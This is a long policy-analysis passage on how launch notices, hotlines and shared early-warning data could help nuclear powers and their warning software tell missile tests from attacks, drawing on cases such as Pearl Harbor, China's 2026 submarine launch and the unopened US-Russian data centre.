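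A separate check is not fully independent. If the fusion software has joined one missile's plume to another's heading, a check that uses the resulting track will fail for the same reason the classifier did, so the check should use the satellite's own launch point and the radar's own track. The check also depends on the officers who use it. Officers used to trusting the machine might ignore a match that contradicted a score of 0.97, and after years of harmless matches they might stop looking at the items that don't fit.

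### An announced test as cover for an attack

A match with advance notice can also falsely reassure a crew. On the morning of 7 December 1941, Lockard, a radar operator in Hawaii, detected the largest group of aircraft he had ever seen on his screen. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts that he tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact. Some friendly B-17 bombers were due that morning, and headquarters told him that was what he had seen. Within minutes, 353 Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor.

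Japan had not arranged for American bombers to be due at Pearl Harbor when it attacked. The expected flight was enough to explain away the radar contact and end the inquiry, although the contact's size should have raised doubts. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses the days before the attack to illustrate a Bayesian model in which an analyst updates the odds with each new signal. The analyst decides when to warn by weighing a false alert against a missed one, allowing for the time a response would take. A warning crew could treat a launch notice in the same way, as one signal that later ones can outweigh.

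An attacker could also create such an expectation deliberately. When the Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in 1962, it disguised the operation as a strategic exercise in the Arctic. According to the CIA, the Soviets issued skis and fur-lined coats to the troops and told missile engineers they were taking ICBMs to Novaya Zemlya, an island where the Soviet Union had long tested nuclear weapons. The cover story hid a deployment, not an attack, but it shows that a government has used a supposed exercise to hide the movement of nuclear forces.

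Fear of such a trick can be dangerous even if nobody is planning one. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett describes how Soviet leaders in 1983 temporarily mistook the NATO exercise Able Archer for cover for a nuclear strike. A state that feared a disguised attack might disregard notices in a crisis, when they could help most.

Advance notice becomes less reassuring if enemies use it to disguise attacks. In the illustrative crisis, 1% of attacks matched a notice by chance, and a flagged launch with a match had a 1% chance of being an attack. That chance would rise to 17% if enemies hid 20% of their attacks behind notices, and to 34% if they hid half. If every attack came with a notice, a match would not help the crew distinguish attacks from tests, and the chance would remain about 50%, as it was before they checked for a match.

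A common reply is that the number of missiles and their heading would expose an attack disguised as a notified test. An attack meant to destroy another state's nuclear forces needs hundreds of missiles, which a notice of one test can't explain. A warhead heading for a city would not be on course for the ocean impact area given in the notice. The attacker would also lose some surprise, since the other side would have at least a day to point its sensors at the launch area.

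The reply is sound for a large attack if the crew compares the number of missiles it detects with the number in the notice. This is not always easy, because a notified exercise can include several launches, and a crew that expects several missiles will be slower to react to a few more. Russia's annual nuclear exercises involve launches from different places. The Watch, a defence magazine, describes the usual pattern: a submarine in the north fires at Kamchatka, one in the Pacific fires at a range in northern Russia, and sometimes an ICBM leaves Plesetsk while bombers fire cruise missiles. The Washington Free Beacon's *Moscow Conducts Large-Scale Nuclear Attack Drill* quotes a Pentagon spokeswoman as saying after one such drill that the United States had "received the proper notifications" before the launches.

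The American-Russian form of 2000 would not have solved this, because it distinguishes only between a single launch and a multiple launch, which could mean two missiles or 200. If a notice gave the exact number, the crew could treat any launch beyond that number as unannounced. An attacker who opened with an announced missile and followed it with a salvo would then gain a minute or two of doubt at most. If a check on number and heading exposed nine out of ten hidden attacks, the 17% chance of attack in the illustrative crisis would fall back to about 2%.

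A single missile is harder to judge. Barrett points out that Russian leaders might worry about a lone American missile even if its forecast path ended outside Russia, because they might suspect a ruse for a high-altitude nuclear explosion, as Russian officers may have done in 1995. In such an attack, the missile can follow the announced path until the warhead explodes, so neither the number of missiles nor the heading would reveal the attack.

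Such an attack would be risky, since the victim's submarines at sea could still retaliate. Soviet practice suggests that leaders can wait when only one missile is in the air. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident. If officers are as patient, they can accept that a lone missile matches a notified launch while they keep tracking it.

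## Why are some launches announced late or not at all?

A crew can wait out a lone missile more calmly if it has a launch notice that matches, but no agreement obliges China to send one to the United States. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead. The missile flew about 7,300 km, passed over the northern Philippines and came down in the South Pacific. Reports of the impact point range from the waters between Nauru and Tonga to about 300 km east of Tonga. According to *China's sea-cased component and the gaps in Washington's response*, an analysis on the Polish defence news site Defence24, China had never before fired a missile from under the sea into international waters.

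### Two hours at best

China did give notice of the launch. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received it, and China restricted sea and air traffic around the test area. The dispute is over how early the notice came and how much detail it gave. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reported that, two days after the launch, a US State Department official said China had told Washington "only a few hours" beforehand and with too little detail. By August the US had given a more exact figure. ChinaTechNews' *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) quotes Victoria Nibarger, another State Department official, as saying that the countries China notified had "only two hours' notice at best". She added that China had failed to warn some countries that the test might have affected.

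China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave the launch time as 12:01 p.m. in China, according to Radio Royal's *US accuses China of nuclear proliferation after ballistic missile test in Pacific*. Two hours earlier, it was about 10 p.m. on Sunday in Washington, at the end of the Independence Day weekend. Two hours is still long compared with a missile's flight, so a warning crew that had the notice could have used it. But China has no agreed route for getting a message to an American warning crew, whereas Russia has one through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. Somebody had to receive the Chinese message, recognise what it was and pass it on in time. Norway's letter of December 1994 apparently failed at that step, although Norway sent it weeks before its own launch.

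Washington also accused China of sending contradictory notices, which implied a launch over the territory of some American allies. Defence24 reports that navigational warnings suggest China had two options for that day, the route it used and a launch from the Bohai Sea in the north that would have crossed Japan. If so, the two launch points were probably more than 2,000 km apart. A crew with both notices would have had to treat a missile from either place as a probable test, even though China's newest submarine missile could reach the north-western United States from the Bohai Sea. A crew with only the notice for the unused route would have had no notice matching the missile it saw.

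According to Washington, China gave better notice of its previous Pacific test. In that test, on 25 September 2024, China launched an ICBM that flew more than 11,000 km, its first over that ocean since 1980. Alberque and colleagues list the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand as the countries that reportedly received notice. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it, and Japan issued its own warning about falling rocket stages. Outsiders can't check Washington's claim because they can't see the notice for either test.

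In May 2026, two months before the submarine test, Alberque and colleagues called the 2024 notice a hopeful sign that China might accept a formal agreement. They also thought Beijing had probably been more open than usual because the launch was so unusual and it feared its neighbours' reaction. If so, a more limited notice in 2026 is less surprising.

### The demand for 24 hours

On 11 August, 41 governments asked all states at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to announce long-range missile tests and space launches at least 24 hours ahead. They complained about recent tests "in the Pacific area" without naming China. The United States criticised China by name in a separate statement the same day. All 41 governments subscribe to the Hague Code. Russia and India also subscribe but did not join the request.

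China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied at the same meeting. According to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026), he called the July notice a gesture of goodwill and said the Code could not bind China, which had never joined it. He added that China had carried out only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. He said the United States tested most often and neglected its own duty to notify.

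Li is right about the Code, which is not legally binding even on its members. His count of three is accurate only for flights into the Pacific. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, counts the July launch as China's third there. China fires many more missiles over its own territory, and the Pentagon found that China tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined. The charge of American neglect has some historical basis, since Washington withheld its notices under the Code until 2010, but the newspaper's report of the speech gives no recent example.

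The Global Times editorial *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026) makes a better argument, pointing out that there is no universal standard for launch notices and that the strict American ones are mostly a private arrangement with Russia. This fairly answers the complaint that China broke "standard practices", because the Code has no deadline. But the three bilateral launch agreements that set a deadline all require at least 24 hours' notice, and China signed one of them with Russia. The 41 governments were asking China to treat other countries roughly the same way.

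The editorial also dismisses the signatories as mostly unaffected by Chinese tests. This is true of Luxembourg, but less true of the Philippines, which the missile crossed, and of Palau and the Marshall Islands.

### What a notice gives away

China's main stated worry is that launch notices help rivals gather intelligence. A rival can use a notice to position the ships, aircraft and satellites that record a missile's performance, and a longer notice gives them more time to get there. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 75 km in two hours and almost 900 km in 24. The *Global Times* editorial cites unnamed analysts who consider the demand for earlier notice an attempt to probe China's nuclear secrets.

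The worry is reasonable, but China's agreement with Russia makes it a weaker reason to refuse notice altogether. Russia can collect intelligence too, yet China promises it at least 24 hours' notice and an impact area for missiles the agreement covers. The agreement also lets each side leave two launches a year unannounced, and China could ask Washington for the same allowance for its most sensitive tests. China's public warnings to pilots and ships also reveal much of the same information, since outsiders could use them to reconstruct the two options for July.

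Chinese officials also want to protect their mobile missiles, which rely on concealment to survive. Alberque and colleagues explain that routine notices could reveal testing patterns or how the missiles operate. American satellites can detect the launch point even without a notice, but a notice would also give the United States a chance to watch the preparations, including how many vehicles arrive, how far in advance the crew moves, and how long it needs to set up. China accepted this risk when it agreed to notify Russia of launches of missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km, many of which travel by road. A notice could reduce the risk by naming a large launch area, as the American-Soviet agreement allows for submarines. Matching a detected launch to the notice would then be less certain, but this would still be much better than no notice.

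Another objection is that transparency harms a small nuclear force more than a large one. China has roughly 620 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States, and its officials have sometimes argued that launch notices should come only as part of wider arms control that deals with this imbalance. Yet China's arsenal was even smaller in 2009, when it signed a launch notification agreement with Russia. A launch notice does not disclose how many missiles a state has, and the state that tests most sends the most notices. If Li's count is the relevant one, a rule for tests over the Pacific would burden the United States far more than China. A rule that covered every ballistic missile would burden China more, which may be one reason Beijing avoids the subject. Alberque and colleagues suspect that China does not want other countries drawing attention to how often it tests.

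China's agreement with Russia answers the technical objections fairly well, but not the political ones. Russia asked for notice because Chinese missiles were flying towards it, and it is not China's military rival in the western Pacific. American missile tests do not threaten Chinese territory, so Washington has had less to offer in return. Chinese officials also fear that a safer relationship would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. The Pentagon believes Beijing treats military contacts as rewards that it can withdraw, and China did halt talks on nuclear arms control in 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. If uncertainty about its launches makes American commanders more careful, China has a reason to preserve that uncertainty even if an agreement allowed exemptions or vague launch areas.

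That calculation may change as China builds its own early-warning system, because its officers and software will have to assess other countries' launches without much of the information that would help. India, for example, announces its tests under the Hague Code, but those notices go only to subscribers, and China is not one. China objects that the established missile powers wrote the Code without enough regard for developing countries with space programmes, and would prefer to discuss the matter at the United Nations. Staying out of the Code did China little harm when it had no warning crews to inform.

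### States and missiles outside the rules

Pakistan and North Korea have also stayed outside the Code. Pakistan exchanges notices with India, while North Korea has no comparable agreement with anyone. India and China have no such agreement with each other, although India's Agni-V missile can reach major Chinese cities.

Even allies may now give less notice than they used to. Under guidelines that limited its missiles, South Korea had to tell the United States the system's name, the date and the launch area before each test. The two governments ended the guidelines in May 2021, and Alberque and colleagues could not establish whether the notices continue.

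Most agreements also leave out cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power instead of coasting along a ballistic curve. Members of the Code have discussed adding them for years without reaching agreement. Alberque and colleagues suggest covering tests above a certain range, such as 300 km, or those that begin or end outside territorial waters. But in August the 41 governments asked only for notice of ICBM, SLBM and space launches, which would leave out cruise missiles and intermediate-range ballistic missiles such as the Oreshnik.

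The rules partly cover hypersonic weapons. If a long-range ballistic missile carries a manoeuvring glider, a state would arguably have to announce the launch. But the Code and the August statement call only for a planned direction, and a glider can turn after launch. A notice that gave the impact area would be more useful, though the crew could confirm that area only late in the flight.

The orbital weapon that China tested in 2021 undermines the direction limits in China's agreement with Russia. It also undermines the duty to notify in the 1971 American-Soviet agreement, which depends on direction. A crew also has less reason to be reassured when it sees a missile head away from its country.

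### The gaps that matter most to a classifier

China's submarine tests are probably the most serious gap for software that judges launches. There is almost no record of such flights over the open ocean, so a classifier would have to compare a new one with missiles from other places or other countries. Even people with time to study the July launch disagreed about which missile it was. A military expert cited by *Global Times* thought it was probably the new JL-3, while the Federation of American Scientists identified the older JL-2. The notice that the 41 governments asked for would not have settled this, because it gives only the missile's generic class.

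A submarine launch is also harder to dismiss because the missile may be carrying a nuclear weapon. China keeps almost all its warheads apart from its missiles, so an unexpected launch from land in peacetime is unlikely to carry one. Submarines on patrol may be the exception, according to American officials cited by the Federation and, in turn, by Defence24. Submarine launches therefore most need a notice, but the one China gave was late and apparently contradictory.

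Irregular notice is harder for warning software to handle than consistent silence. Engineers can set the software to ignore the lack of notice before a North Korean launch and rely on sensors, because North Korea's frequent tests have provided plenty of sensor data. China announced one Pacific test to several governments in 2024 and another at the last moment in 2026. Two cases are too few to estimate how often China will announce future tests, so engineers cannot work out how much suspicion a missing notice should add.

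Orbital weapons blur the line between a missile and a space launch. A classifier might learn from thousands of harmless rockets that anything entering orbit is safe, and then miss an orbital attack. If engineers corrected this by training it to flag such flights as possible attacks, ordinary satellite launches would cause false alarms. Reliable notices of space launches would help limit these false alarms, and they reveal less about a state's nuclear forces than notices of missile tests do. China already promises to notify Russia of space launches in every direction.

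The exclusion of cruise missiles matters less for systems that look for ICBMs, since a cruise missile does not follow the arc they are built to recognise. It matters more between India and Pakistan, which, as neighbours, have very little time to judge any missile that crosses the border. Sudden increases in range could also mislead software. In March 2026, Iran reportedly fired missiles towards the military base on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, far beyond its self-declared range limit. A program that relied on that limit would have ruled out the correct target.

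### Talks since August 2026

No government has announced talks on launch notification since the dispute in Geneva, though the nuclear powers have discussed related subjects. In late September, Trump asked Xi for arms control talks that included Russia, according to the White House account in Sputnik's *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026). Other contacts between Washington and Beijing concerned nuclear explosions. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two governments were considering such visits. Chinese officials denied proposing them.

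Officials from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states met in New York in the week of 5 October. The Arms Control Association learned of the meeting from diplomats who spoke anonymously, and none of the governments had publicly said what was discussed (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). France, which chairs the group, had put measures to reduce strategic risks on the year's agenda, so the officials may have discussed launch notices. But at a public event that week, an American official accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational".

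The day before the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) urged the United States and China to begin talks on notifying each other of ballistic missile tests. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps for managing those risks. However, Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts in their arsenals. A three-way notification agreement would still face an obstacle because Russia has long insisted that Britain and France take part in any nuclear talks that go beyond itself and the United States.

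## Can a hotline clear up a false alarm in time?

A government that detects a launch with no matching notice can still ask the other side what it is. *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace, explains that a hotline depends on an understanding that when one side calls, the other will answer. The equipment can be very simple, so a hotline's value depends mostly on whether the other side answers.

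### Who is on the line

Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline because messages had travelled so slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. At 9:42 a.m. Washington time on 26 October 1962, the American ambassador in Moscow received a Soviet letter proposing a way out of the crisis. Staff had to translate, encrypt and transmit the letter, and it reached the State Department after 9 p.m., according to Pulse Nigeria's *The hotlines between governments in times of crisis*.

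The June 1963 agreement linked the two governments by telegraph instead of telephone, to give leaders time to read carefully before replying. The governments updated the technology in 1971, 1984 and 1988. Alberque and colleagues list 17 hotlines set up between 1963 and 2024, and China is a party to eight of them.

Some hotlines connect leaders, while others connect defence ministers, generals or offices staffed day and night. A leader has the authority to decide how to respond, but aides have to find and brief the leader first. A duty officer can answer immediately but may only be authorised to confirm receipt of the message.

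### A call against the clock

A hotline call about a missile has several steps, and each takes time. The table below sets these steps against Blair's timetable for an ICBM. The officers' call starts at the warning teams' first assessment, the leaders' call starts at the president's briefing, and a decision is due by about minute 17. The durations of the steps are guesses, but they show where the time would go.

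| Step | Leaders' call, starting at minute 9 | Duty officers' text link, starting at minute 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide to ask** | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| **Connect and translate the question** | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| **Find someone who knows** | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| **Translate and send the reply** | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| **Reply arrives** | Minute 22 | Minute 10 |

The leaders' reply arrives five minutes too late. The duty officers' reply arrives as the president's briefing begins, but a missile from a nearby submarine could have landed by then.

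How long it takes to find someone who can explain an alarm depends on its cause. A misclassified test is the easiest kind to explain over a hotline, because the missile force can look up a planned launch. If the launch was an accident, headquarters may not have heard about it yet. If no missile has flown, an official has to establish that nobody in the country's forces has launched anything, including submarines that may be out of contact.

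A call could also arrive in time if the leaders can wait for it, as they can when only one or two missiles are in the air. They have the least time in an apparent mass attack, when reassurance is also hardest to believe. Officers resolved the alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 using their own sensors and judgement rather than an answer from the other capital.

There is much more time to use a hotline after an alarm is over, because the sender no longer has to finish a message within a missile's flight time. If the other side notices aircraft that took off during the alarm, as American aircraft did in November 1979, a message explaining why they took off could prevent a second alarm.

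### Washington and Moscow

The American-Soviet hotline has the best record. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the two powers used it dozens of times, and quotes Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who in 1983 called it "invaluable in major crises". They exchanged messages over it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, for example. But *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their usefulness in a crisis. The 1967 war also lasted six days, so the messages sent then are little evidence of how well a hotline would work in an alarm that lasts 20 minutes.

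A more recent case came much closer to those timescales. Russia sent Washington an "automatic notification" 30 minutes before it fired its Oreshnik missile at Dnipro on 21 November 2024, according to the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov (*Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro*, Meduza, 2024). A US official told Semafor only that the notice came "briefly before the launch" (*Russia informed US of ballistic missile attack on Ukraine, US official confirms*, 2024). The notice went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres.

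Half an hour was enough because Russia sent the message before the launch, so nobody in Washington had to decide to ask a question or wait for a reply while the missile was flying. American officials could also check the notice against other information, since the Pentagon had been briefing Kyiv for days about a possible attack, according to Janes. The missile was easy to mistake for something else. AFP's *Russia says notified US before firing hypersonic missile at Ukraine* (2024) reported that Kyiv accused Russia of firing an ICBM.

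According to TASS, a Pentagon spokeswoman said afterwards that neither country had changed its nuclear posture. The unchanged posture is weak evidence that the notice prevented anything, because a single missile heading for Ukraine might not have alarmed American commanders anyway. It is better evidence that the channel still worked during the worst period in US-Russian relations for decades.

In February 2026, the month New START expired, the United States and Russia restored their high-level military talks, which gave senior officers a regular way to discuss problems. The announcement followed a meeting in Abu Dhabi between the head of US European Command, General Alexus Grynkewich, and senior Russian and Ukrainian officers. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that an emergency line for keeping the two militaries out of each other's way had stayed open while the talks were suspended.

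### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. To use the military link, one capital requests a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, according to Knickmeyer (2023), in *'It just rang'*. That is about a hundred times as long as an ICBM's flight. The agreement does not prevent officials from talking sooner, but China has often chosen not to.

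After American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, Chinese officials took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador, according to Freeman and McFarland, or 24 hours, according to Pacific Forum. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, a Pentagon adviser recalled that the telephone rang unanswered. Officials spoke about 24 hours later. In February 2023, China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused to speak to his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

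The equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement for the Pentagon, told Knickmeyer that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings. But when a call concerned anything sensitive, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons. Chinese officials rarely speak to foreigners in a crisis until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. A junior officer who spoke without permission could be accused of being under foreign influence. Chinese leaders also fear that hotlines, like other safety measures, embolden the United States, much as seat belts might encourage a driver to speed.

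None of these incidents was a missile alarm, and in each China was the offended party or wanted to show displeasure. It had less reason to hurry than if American officers thought Chinese missiles were on their way. In the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack before the US election, its generals did take a call from General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Fear of war may therefore make China answer faster. But the officer who answers might still need permission to speak, and a missile alarm leaves no time to get it.

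### The missile that India did not explain

India and Pakistan have had a hotline since 1971. On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which came down near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu and damaged houses but killed nobody. India did not use the hotline between the two armies' top commanders, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). Air force officials were busy shutting down the missile systems to prevent another launch.

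The same sources said Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistan's military had heard nothing from India and went public the next day. India admitted the launch on 11 March and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August, India's air force blamed the accident on three officers who had departed from procedure, and dismissed them (Kadidal 2022). *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, published by the Pakistani think tank CASS, disputes an anonymous Indian claim that India had told Pakistan earlier. CASS has an interest in the dispute, but it correctly notes that India's official statements mention no such message.

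A call might not have reached Pakistan before the missile landed, since a BrahMos crosses the border within minutes or even seconds of coming into view. It could still have arrived while Pakistan was deciding whether to strike back. India knew the missile was its own and could have called without waiting for Pakistan to ask, but it was embarrassing to admit, and India took two days to do so.

### When a denial is informative

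A state would answer the hotline and say that nothing was happening whether or not it had just launched an attack, so its denial does not change the odds. If the chance of an attack was 50% before the call, it is still 50% afterwards.

The crew learns more from an answer it can check. Suppose the other side replies that it has launched one missile as a test and names an impact point in the ocean, and radar then shows the missile heading there. If 90% of honest testers but only 5% of attackers could give such an answer, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to about 5%. An attacker might be able to give it if, for example, it planned to detonate the missile at high altitude on the way to the stated point.

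A hotline, like a launch notice, is little help when the alarm is for a missile that doesn't exist. The other side has no missile to describe and can only say "we have launched nothing", which an attacker would say too. An honest denial can also be wrong, because the official who gives it may not yet know about an accidental launch by a distant unit.

Admissions are usually more credible than denials because they tend to harm the speaker. India would have had to admit to firing a missile into its neighbour's territory. An attacker could make the same admission to disguise the first shot of an attack, but a victim facing one missile could wait to see whether others followed.

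An unanswered call is not strong evidence of an attack, because an attacker has good reason to answer and lie. China has left calls unanswered in crises often enough that its silence means almost nothing. Frightened officers may still see an unanswered call as a sign of attack.

Milley's 2020 call to his Chinese counterpart is the nearest thing to evidence that a rival can believe a reassurance. He said that President Trump would not start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, which had already passed Chinese worries to the Pentagon, so Milley knew which fear to address. Beijing also had weeks to see that no attack came, whereas a warning crew would have minutes.

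Hotlines can also make matters worse. Miller (2021) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that states can use them to send threats instead of reassurance, though he still considers them "an insurance policy worth having".

### An alarm that the caller cannot explain

In June 1980, SAC's officers could ask NORAD whether any sensor had detected a launch, which was a question with a definite answer. Hotline questions work best when they are that specific. If an officer can give the place, minute and heading of a launch, the other side can look it up. But if the officer's AI system reports only a 93% chance of attack, the officer can ask little more than "are you attacking us?", and the other side's denial will change nothing.

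Without a place and time, the other side's staff would also have to check every missile unit, so their answer, already the slowest step of the call, would take longer. The caller would not know which answer should cancel the alarm. News of a satellite launch might explain a score based mostly on an infrared plume, but not one based mostly on troop movements.

Officers may believe the AI over a foreign official on the hotline. The students in Skitka's experiment often believed the computer over reliable gauges, and an official with a motive to lie is much less trustworthy than a gauge. Voice and video are also easier to fake than they once were, which favours a text link that authenticates its messages.

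AI could shorten parts of the call. Good machine translation might save a minute or two each way, and software that kept each sensor's findings could draft a specific question. But faster warning software would not help the other side find out any sooner what its own forces had done. Nobody has published an account of a hotline call about an AI-generated alarm, so these effects remain untested.

After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That should keep a person available to make the call, but it does not ensure that the person can explain the alarm.

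### Proposals for stronger links

Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, has proposed a text-only hotline between Washington and Beijing. As Freeman and McFarland describe it, engineers could protect a text link more easily against wartime damage, and a Chinese official could confirm receipt without giving a formal reply. An American crew would then know that someone was looking into its question, but would still have to wait for an answer from people with authority to give it. Neither government has announced plans to build such a link.

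Freeman and McFarland also want quieter channels that politicians are less likely to cut off, including regular low-profile meetings, contacts between retired generals, and a nonpartisan coordinator attached to the US National Security Council. These would be too slow to clear up a missile alarm, but they might help in the days before one, when each side is deciding how suspicious to be.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs a project called CATALINK to build a resilient communications system for use worldwide. It could connect nuclear-armed states that have no link with each other, and keep working after damage to ordinary networks. It would not solve the American problem with China, whose officials do not answer a working hotline.

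China and the United States have made a little progress. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Officers discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The memorandum was still unsigned in mid-November, and disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*.

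The White House also said in September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. By 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has said each side would use the channel to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In a false missile alarm, that warning might not come in time, because the state whose software made the mistake might not realise it until after the other state had.

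## What would sharing early-warning data add, and why has it failed so far?

Shared early-warning data would already be arriving when an alarm began, so neither country would have to call the other. Sharing could also expose a false alarm when nothing has been launched, which launch notices can't do. If one country's screens show 100 missiles leaving a missile field, and the other's satellites have detected no plumes there, the fault probably lies in the first country's system.

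Forden, writing for the Cato Institute, counted at least four false nuclear alerts in 20 years and credited countries' own satellites with reassuring their leaders in three of them. In the fourth, in 1983, Soviet satellites mistook a reflection for a missile launch from Montana. An American feed would probably have shown no launch, because American satellites viewed the base from other angles and would not have caught the same reflection.

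### The agreements of 1998 and 2000

In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to give each other continuous information on the missile and space launches that their warning systems detected. Russia's system was the main worry. The Congressional Budget Office's *Improving Russia's Access to Early-Warning Information* (1998), published the same week, estimated that the Russian satellites assigned to watch the American missile fields covered them for less than 17 hours a day. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* recounts that officials had prepared little for the promise and had yet to settle the essential details.

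Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, settled many of them in June 2000, when they signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in a former kindergarten in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) called for 16 Americans and 19 Russians to run it, with another 62 Russians as guards, cooks and other support staff. Two officers from each country would be on duty at all hours.

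The reporting would widen in three phases. In phase one, each side would report every launch it detected of either country's ICBMs and SLBMs and, with rare exceptions, space rockets. Phase two would add the two countries' other ballistic missiles if they flew further than 1,500 km or higher than 500 km. Phase three would add other states' missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 km if they were heading over or towards Russia or the United States. Each side would also report any foreign launch that it thought might confuse the other's warning system.

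A report would include details such as the time, place and heading, which a crew could also check against a launch notice. Each side would process its data first and send the result in "near real time, if possible", without naming the sensor. A Russian officer would therefore learn that the Americans had detected a missile, but not whether they had used a satellite, a radar or both.

A more serious gap was that the form was for reporting launches and had no entry for saying that a check had found none. An officer seeing a false alarm would have had to interpret silence, which could mean that no missile had flown, that the line had failed or that the launch fell outside the current phase. The memorandum gave the centre the task of resolving ambiguous situations but left the procedure to a joint commission.

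A second memorandum, of December 2000, required the two sides to announce launches between 24 hours and 30 days ahead and confirm them within 48 hours afterwards, the same limits that Russia later agreed with China. Bleek (2001), in *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*, reported that it covered ballistic missiles with a range or altitude above 500 km but let the parties exempt combat launches, as well as space launches for reasons such as national security. It also asked for voluntary warning when a state forced a satellite out of orbit. The notices would run through the Moscow centre, according to a Russian Foreign Ministry factsheet reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), so the second memorandum depended on the first.

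### New Year in Colorado

The US and Russian militaries had already tried working side by side. Officials feared that computers might treat the year 2000 as 1900, causing a Russian warning satellite to shut down or send false data. The United States spent $4.5 million on a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, and 18 or 19 Russian officers came to help staff it.

Each shift had three officers from each country and two American translators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), they received data from NORAD and had a secure telephone line to Moscow. They also tested a website where both countries could post planned launches. Before midnight on New Year's Eve, they saw Russian forces fire three Scud missiles at Chechnya, although these flew less than the 500 km minimum that the operation was meant to cover. They saw no unexpected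 launch, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

Only the Americans supplied data. American officials had wanted both countries' systems to feed the centre, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* reported that Russia refused to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of its own. The Americans shared processed information and kept the raw data inside NORAD. The Colorado centre is good evidence that Russian and American officers could stand watch together, and that a deadline could bring their governments to an agreement within months. No alarm came, so it doesn't show how they would have handled one.

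### Why the Moscow centre never opened

The memorandum of June 2000 barred construction of the centre until the two sides had agreed who would be liable for damage, and it put off the question of taxes until they had designed the centre. Russia then insisted that the United States pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the building work. American officials did not want to set a precedent for other projects. In 2001 Fox News reported that Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said the centre could start testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides resolved these disputes within two months.

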